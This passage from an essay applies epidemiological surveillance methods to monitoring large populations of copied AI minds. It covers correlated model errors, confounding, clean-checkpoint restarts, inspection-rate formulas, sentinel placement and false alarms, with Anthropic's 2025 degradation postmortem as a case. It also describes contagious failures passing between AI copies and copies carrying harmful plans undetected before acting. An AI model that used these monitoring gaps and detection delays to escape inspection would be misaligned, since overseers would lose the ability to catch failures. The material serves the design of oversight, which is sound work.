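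However, the correlation between pairs does not determine the chance that everything fails at once. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) construct two hypothetical three-component systems that match in how often each component works and how often each pair works together. All three components work 39% of the time in one system and 33% in the other, and the chance that all three fail also differs by six percentage points. An operator therefore has to measure simultaneous failure directly, which could take a very long time if it is rare.

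### How often do language models fail together?

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

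*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. An operator who buys a second model from another company may get less protection than expected. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98% of questions, but the models with the right answer were sometimes outvoted.

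Runs of the same model agree even more. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran four small models separately on questions that invite common misconceptions. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for two runs of the same model and 0.40 for two different models. By the formula above, ten copies correlated at 0.68 count as about 1.4 independent ones.

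Bhardwaj and colleagues found an even closer match on longer tasks. When one instance of a Mistral model handed work to another, both failed in 90% of the tasks in which at least one did. If the two had failed independently, each at the test's rate of roughly 38%, that figure would have been only 23%. Some of the overlap could have come from the handover, since a bad result from one agent makes the next one's job harder. But contagion cannot explain the overlap in another arrangement, where two instances of the model received the same task and never saw each other's output. Both still failed in 83–85% of the tasks in which either did.

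Copies can also fail together because a task is hard, rather than because they share a defect. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data that Kim and colleagues used, this time allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

The task itself can also cause simultaneous failures. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 programs written by various coding agents from the same specification. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 times if their failures had been independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of these coincidences to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Combining programs still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387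 for a single program to 131 for three programs that decided by majority vote.

It is hard to say how much of the correlation is explained by question difficulty, because Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, because any question that most of them got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. An investigator who studied only the copies of one mind could likewise blame the task for a flaw that all the copies shared.

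Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had a better measure of difficulty, which was how much the 100 people who labelled every item disagreed. The nine judges, language models from seven families, were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than that of independent judges would have been, and difficulty explained only about 7% of that gap. This is good evidence that models share real blind spots, but it concerns wrong answers to test questions, and dangerous failures might be more or less correlated.

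### Telling contagion from a shared defect

Suppose 40 of 10,000 copies have failed. Investigators sort all 10,000, including the healthy ones, by whether they had a suspected exposure, and compare the failure rates of the two groups. *Principles of Epidemiology*, a CDC training text, teaches this method as the two-by-two table, with a statistical test of whether chance could explain the difference.

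The contact graph might show that 1,000 copies had read something written by a failed copy, and that 30 of these later failed, compared with 10 of the other 9,000. The readers' failure rate would then be 3%, which is 27 times the 0.11% rate among the others and would suggest contagion.

The investigators might instead find that 2,000 copies had received a recent update, and that 38 of these failed, compared with 2 of the other 8,000. The updated copies would have failed 76 times as often (1.9% against 0.025%), which suggests that the update caused their failures.

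Both findings could be true of the same 40 failures. If every copy that read from a failed copy had also received the update, the full breakdown would be:

| Copies | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated, and read from a failed copy | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Updated only | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Read from a failed copy only | 0 | – | – |
| Neither | 8,000 | 2 | 0.025% |

Epidemiologists call this problem confounding. The same copies had both exposures, so the effect of one inflates the apparent effect of the other. Among updated copies, those that had read something from a failed copy failed about four times as often as the rest, down from 27 times in the simple comparison. Among copies that had read nothing from a failed copy, the update multiplied the failure rate by 32.

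The update therefore looks like the larger cause, but reading still seems to matter. The update may have made copies more susceptible to what they read. Or perhaps the busiest copies both read more messages and triggered the defect more often, in which case reading did no harm. The table cannot show whether reading would be dangerous without the update, because no copy read the messages without also receiving the update. If exactly the same copies had read the messages and received the update, no calculation could separate the effects of the two.

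Statistical tests can also overstate the evidence, because they usually treat every copy as a separate observation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes this error in panels of language models that judge other models' answers, where ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. If all 30 failed readers were working on the same difficult task, the investigators might have one event to explain rather than 30.

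If every copy has had a defect from the start, there are no unaffected copies to compare them with. After the CrowdStrike update, investigators could compare crashed computers with Macs and with Windows machines that had been switched off. For copied minds, the comparison group would be an earlier version or a different lineage.

### Restarting a clean copy

Because the minds can be copied, investigators can also run an experiment that no epidemiologist could perform on a patient. They can take a checkpoint saved before the failure, isolate it from all other copies, and give it the same inputs as the copy that failed, leaving out anything a failed copy wrote, since that could infect it. If the isolated copy also fails, contact with other copies wasn't necessary for the failure. If it stays healthy, they can repeat the run with the failed copies' messages included.

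The same method can resolve the confounding in the table. The investigators would run checkpoints from before and after the update, each with and without the messages. One of these four combinations, a copy that has read the messages but never received the update, did not exist in the original population.

A single restart would rarely be conclusive, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Begin and colleagues found that raising the setting that controls this randomness from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation between runs of one model from 0.85 to 0.54. If a defect causes failure in 2% of runs, ten restarts have an 82% chance of producing no failures. The investigators would need about 150 restarts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

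If every copy fails at once without contact, the defect could be in the weights, the update, the task or an outside source such as a corrupted search index. Investigators would have to replace these one at a time to find it. Giving the same inputs to a different model may help, but if that model also fails, the task could be at fault or the two models could share a blind spot.

Applying the method to brain emulations is an extrapolation, and it could be seriously unethical. If emulations are conscious, 150 restarts would put 150 people in a situation that had already harmed someone just like them, to find out how many of them it would harm.

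## How early does a network of sentinel sites notice an outbreak?

Investigators can't trace contacts or restart clean copies until somebody notices that copies are failing. Health services have the same problem with influenza every winter, and they rely partly on sentinel sites to notice outbreaks. A sentinel clinic is an ordinary clinic that reports what it finds in a standard way, unlike the canary in a coal mine, which gives warning because it differs biologically from the miners.

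### How an influenza network works

About 4,000 clinics and other outpatient providers belong to ILINet, an American network that tracks influenza-like illness. Each week they report their total visits and how many were for influenza-like illness, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. The case definition is a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough or a sore throat. Any clinic can apply it without waiting for a laboratory test, but it also counts people whose symptoms come from other infections.

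The total number of visits is the denominator for the percentage of visits due to influenza-like illness. If a clinic hires a second doctor and sees twice as many patients, its count of influenza-like illnesses will probably double, but the percentage will stay about the same.

The CDC considers a percentage unusually high when it exceeds a baseline, which is the average for weeks with little influenza in the last three seasons plus two standard deviations. The national baseline for the 2025–26 season was 3.1%. Regional baselines ranged from 2.0% around Iowa and Kansas to 4.5% in a region that includes New York, so a percentage that would be normal in New York could be unusually high in Kansas. Copies that do different kinds of work would probably need separate baselines for the same reason.

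ILINet misses people who stay at home, and it is poor at detecting rare illnesses. Its providers recorded more than 124 million visits in the 2024–25 season, an average of about 2.4 million a week. The CDC treats a weekly change of up to 0.1 percentage points, or about 2,400 visits, as stable. A new virus that sent a few hundred people to these clinics would therefore go unnoticed among the visits for coughs and colds.

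The United States uses universal reporting for that danger. Since 2007, human infection with a novel influenza A virus has been a nationally notifiable condition, meaning that health authorities want every case reported. Universal reporting can reveal an outbreak from a single patient, but only if a doctor thinks to test for the virus.

An operator of copied minds could use both systems. Software could check every copy's log for a few forbidden actions, while the operator examined a small number of copies in much greater depth. Physical access would rarely limit which copies the operator could examine. A water company can put sensors only where it can reach the pipes. In online networks, according to *Wiggins* (2015), a monitor can probe almost any node about equally easily.

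The choice of which copies to examine still matters. Public health laboratories often receive samples that have already tested positive elsewhere, so the CDC doesn't use the percentage of positive tests from these laboratories to judge how much influenza is circulating. An operator who examined only the copies that users had complained about would likewise find a high failure rate and learn little about the rest of the population.

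### How far an outbreak gets before discovery

Plant epidemiologists have a simple formula for how widespread a disease will be when inspectors first find it. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015), in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, considered inspectors who examine N plants at regular intervals of length Δ while the disease grows at an exponential rate r. The expected prevalence at first discovery is

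E(q*) = rΔ/N

which is the rate of growth divided by the rate of inspection.

The formula follows from counting the cases that inspectors should have found so far. When a share q of the population is infected, random inspections find cases at an average rate of qN/Δ. Because q grows exponentially, the sum of this rate over the whole outbreak up to that moment is qN/(rΔ). The chance that inspectors have found nothing by then is

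exp(−qN/(rΔ))

This is an exponential distribution, and its mean is rΔ/N.

Suppose an operator inspects 1,000 of a million copies each day and the number of failed copies doubles daily. Then r is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), so the expected prevalence at discovery is 0.0693%, or about 700 copies.

Individual outbreaks would vary widely around that average. In half of them, the operator would find a case before 480 copies had failed, but in one out of 20, more than 2,000 would fail before the operator found one. The derivation also treats inspection as continuous, which is a rough approximation when the outbreak doubles between rounds. Modeling the daily rounds separately raises the average only slightly, to about 720.

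The formula gives a prevalence rather than a number of cases, and it does not include the size of the population. If the same operator had a billion copies and still inspected 1,000 a day, it would expect about 700,000 failures before the first discovery. To find an outbreak in the original million copies at about seven cases, it would have to inspect 100,000 a day.

Parnell and colleagues tested the formula against models of spatial spread and data from real plant epidemics and found it robust. That result may not hold for copied minds, which could exchange messages much faster than disease spreads between plants.

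### When cases double every hour

If the number of failed copies doubles every hour, one case can become a million in 20 hours (2^20 is 1,048,576). A failure that began just after the daily inspection would reach every copy before the next inspection. The formula would give an expected prevalence of 1.7%, but it assumes that the gap between inspections is short compared with the outbreak, which is not true here.

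If outbreaks start at random times of day, more than half would reach the whole population before the operator found them. In about 17% of outbreaks, every copy would have failed before the first inspection. In another 38%, the first inspection would come so early that 1,000 random checks would miss the few failures present, and the next inspection would be a day away.

The operator could notice an outbreak earlier with the same number of inspections by spreading them through the day. The table compares the options for a population of one million.

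| Failures double every | Inspections | Expected failures at discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,000 once a day | About 700 |
| Hour | 1,000 once a day | Often the whole population |
| Hour | About 42 every hour | About 17,000 |
| Hour | 1,000 every hour | About 700 |

Spreading the inspections through the day would catch the average outbreak before it reached 2% of the population. The operator would need 24 times as many inspections to get back to 700 failures, because the outbreak grows 24 times as fast. Examining more copies once a day would work less well, because even a daily inspection of all one million would come too late for an outbreak that had started more than 20 hours earlier.

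An inspection can also miss a failed copy, or detect the failure only some time after it began. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, added both problems to the formula. If Se is the probability that the test detects a detectable case and λ is the delay before a new case becomes detectable, the expected prevalence becomes

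E(q*) = r·e^(rλ)·Δ/(Se·N)

In the example with daily doubling, a test that catches only half of the detectable failures would raise the expected number of affected copies at discovery from 700 to 1,400. A three-day delay would instead raise it to about 5,500, because the outbreak would double three more times. With hourly doubling, a three-hour delay would have the same effect. Such a delay could occur because a copy carries a harmful plan for hours before acting on it, or because an inspector takes hours to read the copy's files.

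A faster test is not always worth the extra cost. Mastin and colleagues compared two ways of finding *Phytophthora ramorum*, a plant disease, in British rhododendrons. A portable test could detect it after about 3 days and visual inspection after about 14, but the test cost more and missed more infected plants. Visual inspection was nearly twice as cost-effective, because the disease took about 210 days to double at the measured growth rate, so a delay of 11 days hardly mattered. The portable test would have been the better choice if the disease had doubled in less than about 12 days. By the same reasoning, an operator facing a failure that develops quickly should be willing to pay a lot for a test that detects it before the copy acts.

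### Where to put the sentinels

People with many contacts tend to be among the first to catch a disease. Random inspection doesn't target them, and finding them normally requires mapping the whole social network. In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) instead picked people at random, asked them to name their friends, and monitored the friends.

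This works because popular people appear on many lists of friends. If the average number of contacts in a population is μ and its variance is σ², a randomly chosen person's friends have an average of μ + σ²/μ contacts. Suppose that, of 1,000 copies, 990 exchange messages with 10 others each and 10 hubs exchange messages with 500 each. If the hubs' 5,000 contacts are spread evenly over all the copies, an ordinary copy has about five hubs among its ten contacts. A random contact of a randomly picked copy therefore has about a 50% chance of being a hub, compared with 1% for the copy itself.

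During the H1N1 influenza epidemic, from September to December 2009, Christakis and Fowler followed 319 randomly chosen Harvard undergraduates and 425 students those undergraduates had named as friends. Based on diagnoses by the university's health service, the epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends than in the random group. Their statistical test could have detected the difference by day 16, which was 46 days before the epidemic's estimated peak.

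When Christakis and Fowler used the students' own reports of fever and other symptoms, the lead shrank to 3.2 days. Medical staff diagnosed 8% of the students, while 32% reported an illness that met the study's definition, so the diagnoses probably caught the more severe cases. A sentinel network's lead time can therefore vary with how cases are counted, even in a single epidemic. Asking students how popular they thought they were did not help detect the outbreak earlier, which suggests that an operator should use records of contact rather than ask copies how central they are.

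Shao, Hossain and colleagues (2016), in *Forecasting the Flu*, found that the friend method can fail. They simulated an influenza-like disease 100 times on each of two networks. On a network of internet routers in which the average node had about 4 connections and the largest hub had 2,312, the friends' epidemic peaked an average of 11 days early. In a simulated Miami of two million people, where the average person had about 50 contacts and nobody had more than 425, the friends gave no lead.

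Copy populations could resemble either network. If a few copies coordinate thousands of others, those coordinators would make excellent sentinels for a contagious failure, but a population that works in small, equal teams may have no hubs worth finding. An operator with a complete contact graph could look up the hubs, but the friend method could still be useful where records were incomplete. The operator would pick a copy at random and examine one of the copies it had recently received something from.

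The direction of contact matters too. A copy that reads messages from thousands of others is likely to encounter a contagious failure early, but one that only sends messages would be a poor sentinel because it couldn't catch a failure from the others, even if it might spread one very widely.

Choosing the most connected copies one by one can waste sentinels, since two hubs in the same team will often meet the same failure at nearly the same time. Jure Leskovec and colleagues addressed this problem in 2007 for sensors in water pipes and for readers who want to learn of big stories early by following only a few blogs. The best arrangement depends on whether the aim is to detect as many outbreaks as possible, to detect them quickly, or to limit how many nodes they reach before detection. All three aims have diminishing returns, because a new sensor adds less when others are already nearby. One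 can therefore choose the best single site, then the site that adds most to it, and so on. If every site costs the same, this procedure is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible score.

Shao and colleagues also require the chosen group to have a good chance of catching the outbreak. Some nodes are infected very early in the outbreaks that reach them, but most outbreaks don't reach them. Shao and colleagues therefore simulated many outbreaks and chose nodes that were infected both early and reliably. An operator could do the same with its contact graph, but the simulations would miss any spread through channels the graph left out.

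A sentinel can be something the copies share, such as a file or a common memory, rather than a copy. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2017), in *A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts*, studied citrus diseases that insects carry from tree to tree. They found that inspecting either the trees or the insects was generally cheaper than inspecting both. Shared files and memories play a role somewhat like that of the insects. If most copies read the same few files, inspecting those files could take much less work than inspecting the copies.

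Hubs have no such advantage as sentinels for a shared defect, because it doesn't spread through the contact graph. To detect one, the operator would want sentinels that cover every version, task and type of hardware. The operator also needs a random group to estimate prevalence, because hubs catch a contagious failure early and would make it look more common than it is. If the operator watches both groups and the hubs fail well before the random copies, the failure is probably contagious, although the hubs might be busier and trigger a shared defect sooner.

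### What counts as a failed mind?

All of these methods need a case definition, which is harder to write for minds than for plants. The operator could count a copy as failed when it takes a forbidden action, writes certain material into its memory, or gives wrong answers in a test. A definition based on actions is the easiest to apply consistently, but it detects a failure only after some damage has been done. The other two might give earlier warning, but they would also count copies that would never have done anything wrong.

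Epidemiologists often deal with this by distinguishing suspected, probable and confirmed cases. For copies, a suspicious memory entry might count as a suspected case, and a forbidden action in the log as a confirmed one. The operator could then act cautiously on suspected cases but report confirmed ones separately, so that nobody mistakes a rise in suspected cases for a rise in harm.

Whoever applies the definition must apply it the same way everywhere. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes eight standard fields for recording how professionals work with AI systems. A language model would score each interaction on whether it fits the evidence and the relevant policy, without access to the system's internals. In a small trial, the scoring model gave the same scores in two runs. That is a useful start, but a model can be consistently wrong, particularly if it tends to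 miss the same errors as the systems it judges. Tempest-Walters leaves the scoring model's reliability at scale to future work.

Case definitions also change. Until the 2021–22 season, ILINet counted a visit only if the patient had no known cause of illness other than influenza. The CDC then dropped this condition, so clinics now count some visits they would previously have excluded. An operator that revised its definition during an outbreak would have to apply the new one to old records too, or the revision could look like a change in the failure rate. Such revisions would be hard to avoid if contagious beliefs mutated as they spread.

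For brain emulations and other digital people, the definition of a case would be a moral and political question. This is speculation, but the most convenient test might be how far a copy had departed from the original, and by that test anyone who had learned something or changed her mind would be a case. An employer could also define the wish to resign as a failure and suppress it by isolating everyone who expressed it. A definition limited to specific harmful acts would give later warning but be much harder to abuse.

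### The cost of false alarms

The formula for discovery assumes that inspectors never mistake a healthy plant for an infected one. That was reasonable for the rhododendrons because a laboratory would confirm every suspected case. If inspections of copies wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy ones, the 1,000 inspections each day in the earlier example would produce about one false alarm. At the expected time of discovery, a round of inspections would find an average of 0.7 real failures, so a flagged copy would be more likely to be healthy than failed.

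If the operator paused the flagged copy and 50 of its contacts after every alarm, false alarms would cause more than 18,000 pauses a year. With ordinary software, this would mean lost work and staff who had learned to ignore alarms, but if the copies are digital people, each of these pauses would be a wrongful detention. A second, independent test could prevent most of them, but it would add to the delay λ.

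Alarms based on a baseline, like ILINet's, also produce false alarms. If the weekly figures are normally distributed, about 2.3% of quiet weeks will exceed the average by more than two standard deviations, which is roughly one false alarm a year. An operator that checked every hour against the same threshold would get about 200.

Raising the threshold to four standard deviations would cut false alarms to about one every three or four years. An outbreak would have to produce twice as many excess failures to cross the higher threshold, which would delay detection by only one doubling time if the outbreak is growing exponentially. Real copies would probably cause more false alarms than this, because copies with the same weights tend to make mistakes together, making bursts of harmless errors more common than a normal distribution predicts.

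### Thirty days of degraded answers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a failure that took the company about a month to find and fix. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, where the model gave worse answers. Some users complained within days, but the company found their complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

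On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing accidentally sent more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests for Sonnet 4. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

Two other bugs appeared in late August. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

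The delay was probably due to insensitive tests rather than too few inspections. If engineers had examined 1,000 random requests a day with a test that reliably recognised the fault, they would have had a 99.97% chance of finding at least one bad answer on the first day. Anthropic ran evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first, but its evaluations were noisy and missed the degradation that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. In the extended formula, Se was close to zero, and increasing N cannot make up for that.

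The error also looked more serious when measured by users rather than requests. At first it affected fewer than one request in a hundred. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the error lasted had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next ones were likely to go there too.

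Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation by restricting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic kept those rules and promised better tools for investigating complaints, as well as more sensitive evaluations that would run continuously on the systems its customers use. Privacy and investigation would conflict more with brain emulations, because thoroughly inspecting a copy's memory might amount to reading a person's private thoughts.

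This fault was in the infrastructure that served the models, and it did not spread from one copy to another. The description of it also comes from the company itself. But a contagious failure with equally vague symptoms would have had the same 30 days to spread.

### Counting copies from outside

A developer at least knows how many requests its models receive. Researchers, journalists and regulators usually have only public reports of incidents, so they cannot calculate how many incidents occur per request.

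Abraham and colleagues, whose comparison of self-driving car records was described earlier, argue that incident databases become more useful when combined with information about how many systems are in use, what incentives people have to report, and how experts interpret the pattern. They apply this to deepfakes as well as to cars. Knowing how many systems are in use can reverse a conclusion. Suppose reported failures rise from 10 to 40 in a month while the number of running copies rises from 10,000 to 100,000. The failure rate has fallen from 1 to 0.4 per 1,000 copies, even though the count has quadrupled.

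A company that punishes teams for reporting failures could produce the opposite error. The count may fall while the true rate is rising, and knowing the number of copies will not correct for it. ILINet addresses this by having the same sites report every week, whether or not anything is wrong. A regulator could require a fixed sample of operators to report the number of failures, running copies and completed tasks at short, regular intervals, even when there are no failures.

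## Why does a canary give warning, and can an identical copy do the same?

Patients at a sentinel clinic fall ill at about the same time as everybody else, but a canary in a coal mine is useful only if it falls ill before the miners do. It falls ill first because it is a different kind of animal. An identical copy of a mind lacks that difference, so it can't give early warning in this way.

### Birds and carbon monoxide

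Miners used to judge the air underground by the flame of a candle or lamp, which carbon monoxide does not affect. The physiologist John Scott Haldane showed that this gas, rather than injury or lack of oxygen, killed most miners who died in colliery accidents, according to *Canaries, germs, and poison gas*, a history of his work. According to Smithsonian Magazine, his investigation of an 1896 explosion at Tylorstown Colliery in Wales led him to propose taking birds or mice underground.

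Rescuers used his mice after the Snaefell mining disaster on the Isle of Man, which killed 19 of a party of 30 men. *Progress in State Medicine*, a medical review from the period, reports that the younger men, who had exerted themselves most, collapsed first. It also reports that rats took twice as long as mice to react to the gas.

Small animals succumb sooner because they breathe much more air relative to their blood volume, so carbon monoxide builds up in their blood faster (Yant, Patty and colleagues, 1930, *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide*). The gas reduces how much oxygen the blood can carry. A man standing beside the bird absorbs it too, but more slowly.

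The US Bureau of Mines measured the difference, and The Colliery Guardian (1913), a British mining journal, printed the results. In air with 0.25% carbon monoxide, a canary showed distress after two minutes and collapsed after three. A mouse showed distress after six minutes and collapsed after 12. A man left the same air after 20 minutes with little discomfort, but became very sick an hour later and needed eight hours to recover. Pigeons were not sensitive enough to be useful, showing only slight distress after 11 minutes.

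The canaries recovered within minutes in fresh air and reacted just as quickly the next time, so rescuers could use the same bird several times a day.

But a canary could stay on its perch in unsafe air. Harrington and Dyer (1921), in *Tests of Carbon Monoxide Detector In Mines*, report that canaries quickly show distress at about 0.15% carbon monoxide, while men doing hard work are already in trouble above 0.1%. The bird's advantage was speed, but Yant and colleagues add that the margin of time was "not very wide" and that an occasional bird tolerated the gas so well that the men were affected first. They recommended keeping the birds active, because an active bird breathes more and reacts sooner.

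By 1921, Harrington and Dyer were testing a pocket-sized glass tube of chemicals that turned green in carbon monoxide. Britain still kept its mine canaries until the end of 1986, when electronic detectors replaced them.

### Chickens, sheep and cats

Health agencies in Florida and several other American states keep small flocks of sentinel chickens outdoors and regularly test their blood for antibodies to West Nile virus and related mosquito-borne viruses. A positive test shows that infected mosquitoes are in the area. Unlike canaries, the chickens rarely become ill, and an adult chicken's blood usually contains too little virus to infect the next mosquito that bites it.

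A chicken gives warning of West Nile virus because it spends every night among mosquitoes and its keepers can take its blood on a fixed schedule. It is no more delicate than a person in this respect, since neither usually shows symptoms. The warning is delayed because the bird needs several days to produce antibodies and the laboratory needs time to find them.

Judging from these two birds, a good sentinel should react more strongly to the hazard than those it protects, meet it earlier, or be easier to examine. It must also not make the hazard worse, and its reaction must predict what would happen to the others.

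That last condition can fail even when the sentinel is very sensitive. *Parallel assessment of male reproductive function in workers and wild rats*, a study of banana plantations in Guadeloupe, concludes that the rats seemed more sensitive than the workers to high levels of pesticides or something else in the environment. Sick rats would therefore be poor evidence that the workers were in danger. *Pets, Genuine Tools of Environmental Pollutant Detection* says that a sentinel should have physiology similar to ours as well as being at least as sensitive.

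The evidence that animals meet these conditions in practice is mixed. Rabinowitz, Gordon and colleagues (2006), in *Animals as Sentinels of Bioterrorism Agents*, searched four decades of biomedical literature for evidence that animals would reveal a biological attack before people fell ill. They found about 6,000 possible sources and kept about 200. They rated the case for early warning as "fair" at best, because the evidence was inconsistent and depended heavily on the disease and the species.

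In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. The human cases occurred within about 4 km of the laboratory, but sheep and cows died in villages up to 50 km downwind, where no people fell ill. In one town the animals had received less than a tenth of the dose that people inhaled near the laboratory. Rabinowitz and colleagues think this suggests that sheep and cows are more susceptible than humans, but point out that the animals may have stayed outdoors longer. Dogs and pigs would give no early warning of anthrax.

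For other diseases, the timing varies. Horses often develop eastern equine encephalitis two weeks before people do. Cats that inhale plague fall ill after one or two days and humans after one to six, so cats give little warning. With botulism, people would probably have symptoms as soon as any animal.

Wild birds can give early warning of West Nile virus, but they also spread it, so they meet one condition and fail another. Rabinowitz and colleagues also found that nobody had data on the normal rate of illness in most of the species that might serve as sentinels. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell whether a few dead crows are unusual.

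### When sentinels spread the disease

In *Using ‘sentinel’ plants to improve early detection of invasive plant pathogens*, Lovell-Read, Parnell and colleagues (2023) calculated what happens when a sentinel reacts quickly but is also infectious. Their example is *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that insects carry between plants and that has killed many olive trees in southern Italy. An infected olive tree takes about 15 months to show symptoms and can infect others in the meantime, while the Madagascan periwinkle, a small flowering plant, shows symptoms after about seven weeks.

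Lovell-Read and colleagues simulated a grove of 1,000 olive trees with periwinkles planted among them. Each plant was healthy, infected without symptoms, or visibly ill. Inspectors examined a random selection of plants at regular intervals and recognised only the visibly ill ones. For each strategy, the researchers simulated 25,000 epidemics and recorded how many olive trees had caught the disease by the time inspectors discovered it. The table shows how much lower that number was than in a grove without periwinkles, when the inspectors divided their effort between the two species in the best way.

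| Inspections | 50 periwinkles | 100 periwinkles | 200 periwinkles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 plants every 150 days | 54% fewer | 50% fewer | 39% fewer |
| 100 plants every 30 days | 2% fewer | 6% fewer | 11% fewer |

The sentinels helped most where inspections were scarce. With 200 periwinkles and only 25 inspections per round, however, most of the periwinkles went unexamined and gave the bacterium more plants to infect. The sentinels helped less when inspections were frequent, but having more periwinkles was then useful because inspectors did not have to keep rechecking the same few.

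Inspecting only sentinels could also be a mistake. When inspectors examined 50 plants every 30 days in a grove with 50 periwinkles, the best mixture to inspect was 17 periwinkles and 33 olive trees, which reduced infections at discovery by 16%. Some other mixtures were worse than having no periwinkles.

These results come from a model, and nobody knows exactly how infectious a periwinkle is. Lovell-Read and colleagues cautiously assumed that a periwinkle without symptoms is far more infectious than an olive tree without symptoms. Periwinkles still helped when the team varied this and other assumptions. But the model treats every plant as equally close to every other, assumes that insects like both species equally, and leaves out the cost of inspections. If the insects much preferred olive trees, the periwinkles might catch the disease too late to help.

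### What an identical copy can offer

An identical copy reacts to a hazard as the rest of the population does, apart from chance and whatever it has picked up since it was made. This makes it an excellent predictor of how the others will react, and the Guadeloupe problem, in which the sentinel falls ill from something that would not harm the others, hardly arises. But unlike a canary, whose metabolism makes it fail sooner, a copy can give warning only if it meets the hazard earlier or somebody watches it more closely.

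Foresters already use sentinels of the same species as the trees they want to protect. *Planting Sentinel European Trees in Eastern Asia as a Novel Method* describes planting European trees where Asian insects can reach them, to find out which insects would be dangerous in Europe. Looking at Asian trees would not be enough to identify these insects. The emerald ash borer, for example, does little damage to ash trees in its native region but has become one of the most important forest pests in North America. Foresters may also have no list of known dangers to consult because, according to *Sentinel Trees as a Tool to Forecast Invasions of Alien Plant Pathogens*, scientists first described most of the pathogens behind forest epidemics after the pathogens had escaped and begun to do harm.

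An operator could similarly send a few copies first into the places where trouble is likely to start. These copies might read public message boards that the others cannot yet see, accept files from strangers, or receive each update a day early. If they stayed well, the operator would let the rest follow.

The warning time is the head start minus both the time the fault takes to appear and the time inspectors take to recognise it. Suppose the sentinels receive an update 24 hours early, the fault appears after 6 hours of use, and inspectors need 3 hours to recognise it. The operator then has 15 hours to cancel the release. If the fault takes 22 hours to appear, the warning comes an hour too late. A day's head start gives no warning of a fault that depends on months of accumulated memories.

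A digital mind might be able to give early warning in a way that no animal can. If hardware allowed a sentinel to run ten times as fast as the other copies, it could go through 30 days of experience in three. This is speculation, and the sentinel would need an environment that responded at its speed. It would gain little if it spent most of its time waiting for replies from slower colleagues, and in a simulated office it would meet only the hazards that the designers had included.

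A copy that is watched more closely than the others resembles a sentinel chicken. An operator that cannot read every copy's memory could read a few copies' memories in full every hour, looking for material that has not yet changed their behaviour. This helps with contagious failures that copies carry for a while before acting on them. It gives no early warning of a fault that appears immediately in every copy, because the closely watched copies would fail at the same time as the rest.

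To be a dead end for infection, as a chicken is, the sentinel should receive messages but not send any. That is easy to arrange in software, but it could make the sentinel less like the other copies. In the two-agent meetings that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, infection passed through a conversation of several turns, and a copy that never replied might not prompt its partner to send the message that would have infected it. An operator could let the sentinel reply and then discard the sentinel, as long as its partner could not carry anything back to the population.

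A canary warns as reliably on its tenth exposure as on its first. A copy that remembers nine attempts to infect it may have become wary, and would then no longer represent copies that have never faced one. For software, restoring the copy to a checkpoint after each exposure would solve this, but if the copy is a person, each reset would erase part of her life.

### Making a sentinel more susceptible

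The operator could instead make a copy more susceptible than the others, as a canary is more susceptible than a miner. This could mean removing the warnings from the copy's instructions, retraining it to be more credulous, or leaving it idle, since idle agents in the earlier experiments succumbed to failures more easily. Such a copy would probably react to weaker or earlier versions of a threat.

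But every change to the sentinel makes it a worse predictor. Imagine that 100 suspicious messages circulate among the copies in a month, and that two of them could start an outbreak. A very credulous sentinel falls for both and for 38 harmless ones, so 5% of its 40 alarms are real. An unmodified copy that catches each dangerous message half the time, and flags each harmless one 1% of the time, would raise about two alarms a month. On average, one would be real, and the copy would miss the other dangerous message.

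The figures are invented, but mine rescuers faced the same trade-off. The Bureau of Mines suggested taking both a mouse and a canary. An operator could likewise use one credulous copy to pick out suspicious messages, then show each of them to several isolated, unmodified copies to see whether ordinary members of the population would be infected. If a dangerous message had a 50% chance of infecting each unmodified copy, the chance of it infecting none of ten would be less than one in a thousand.

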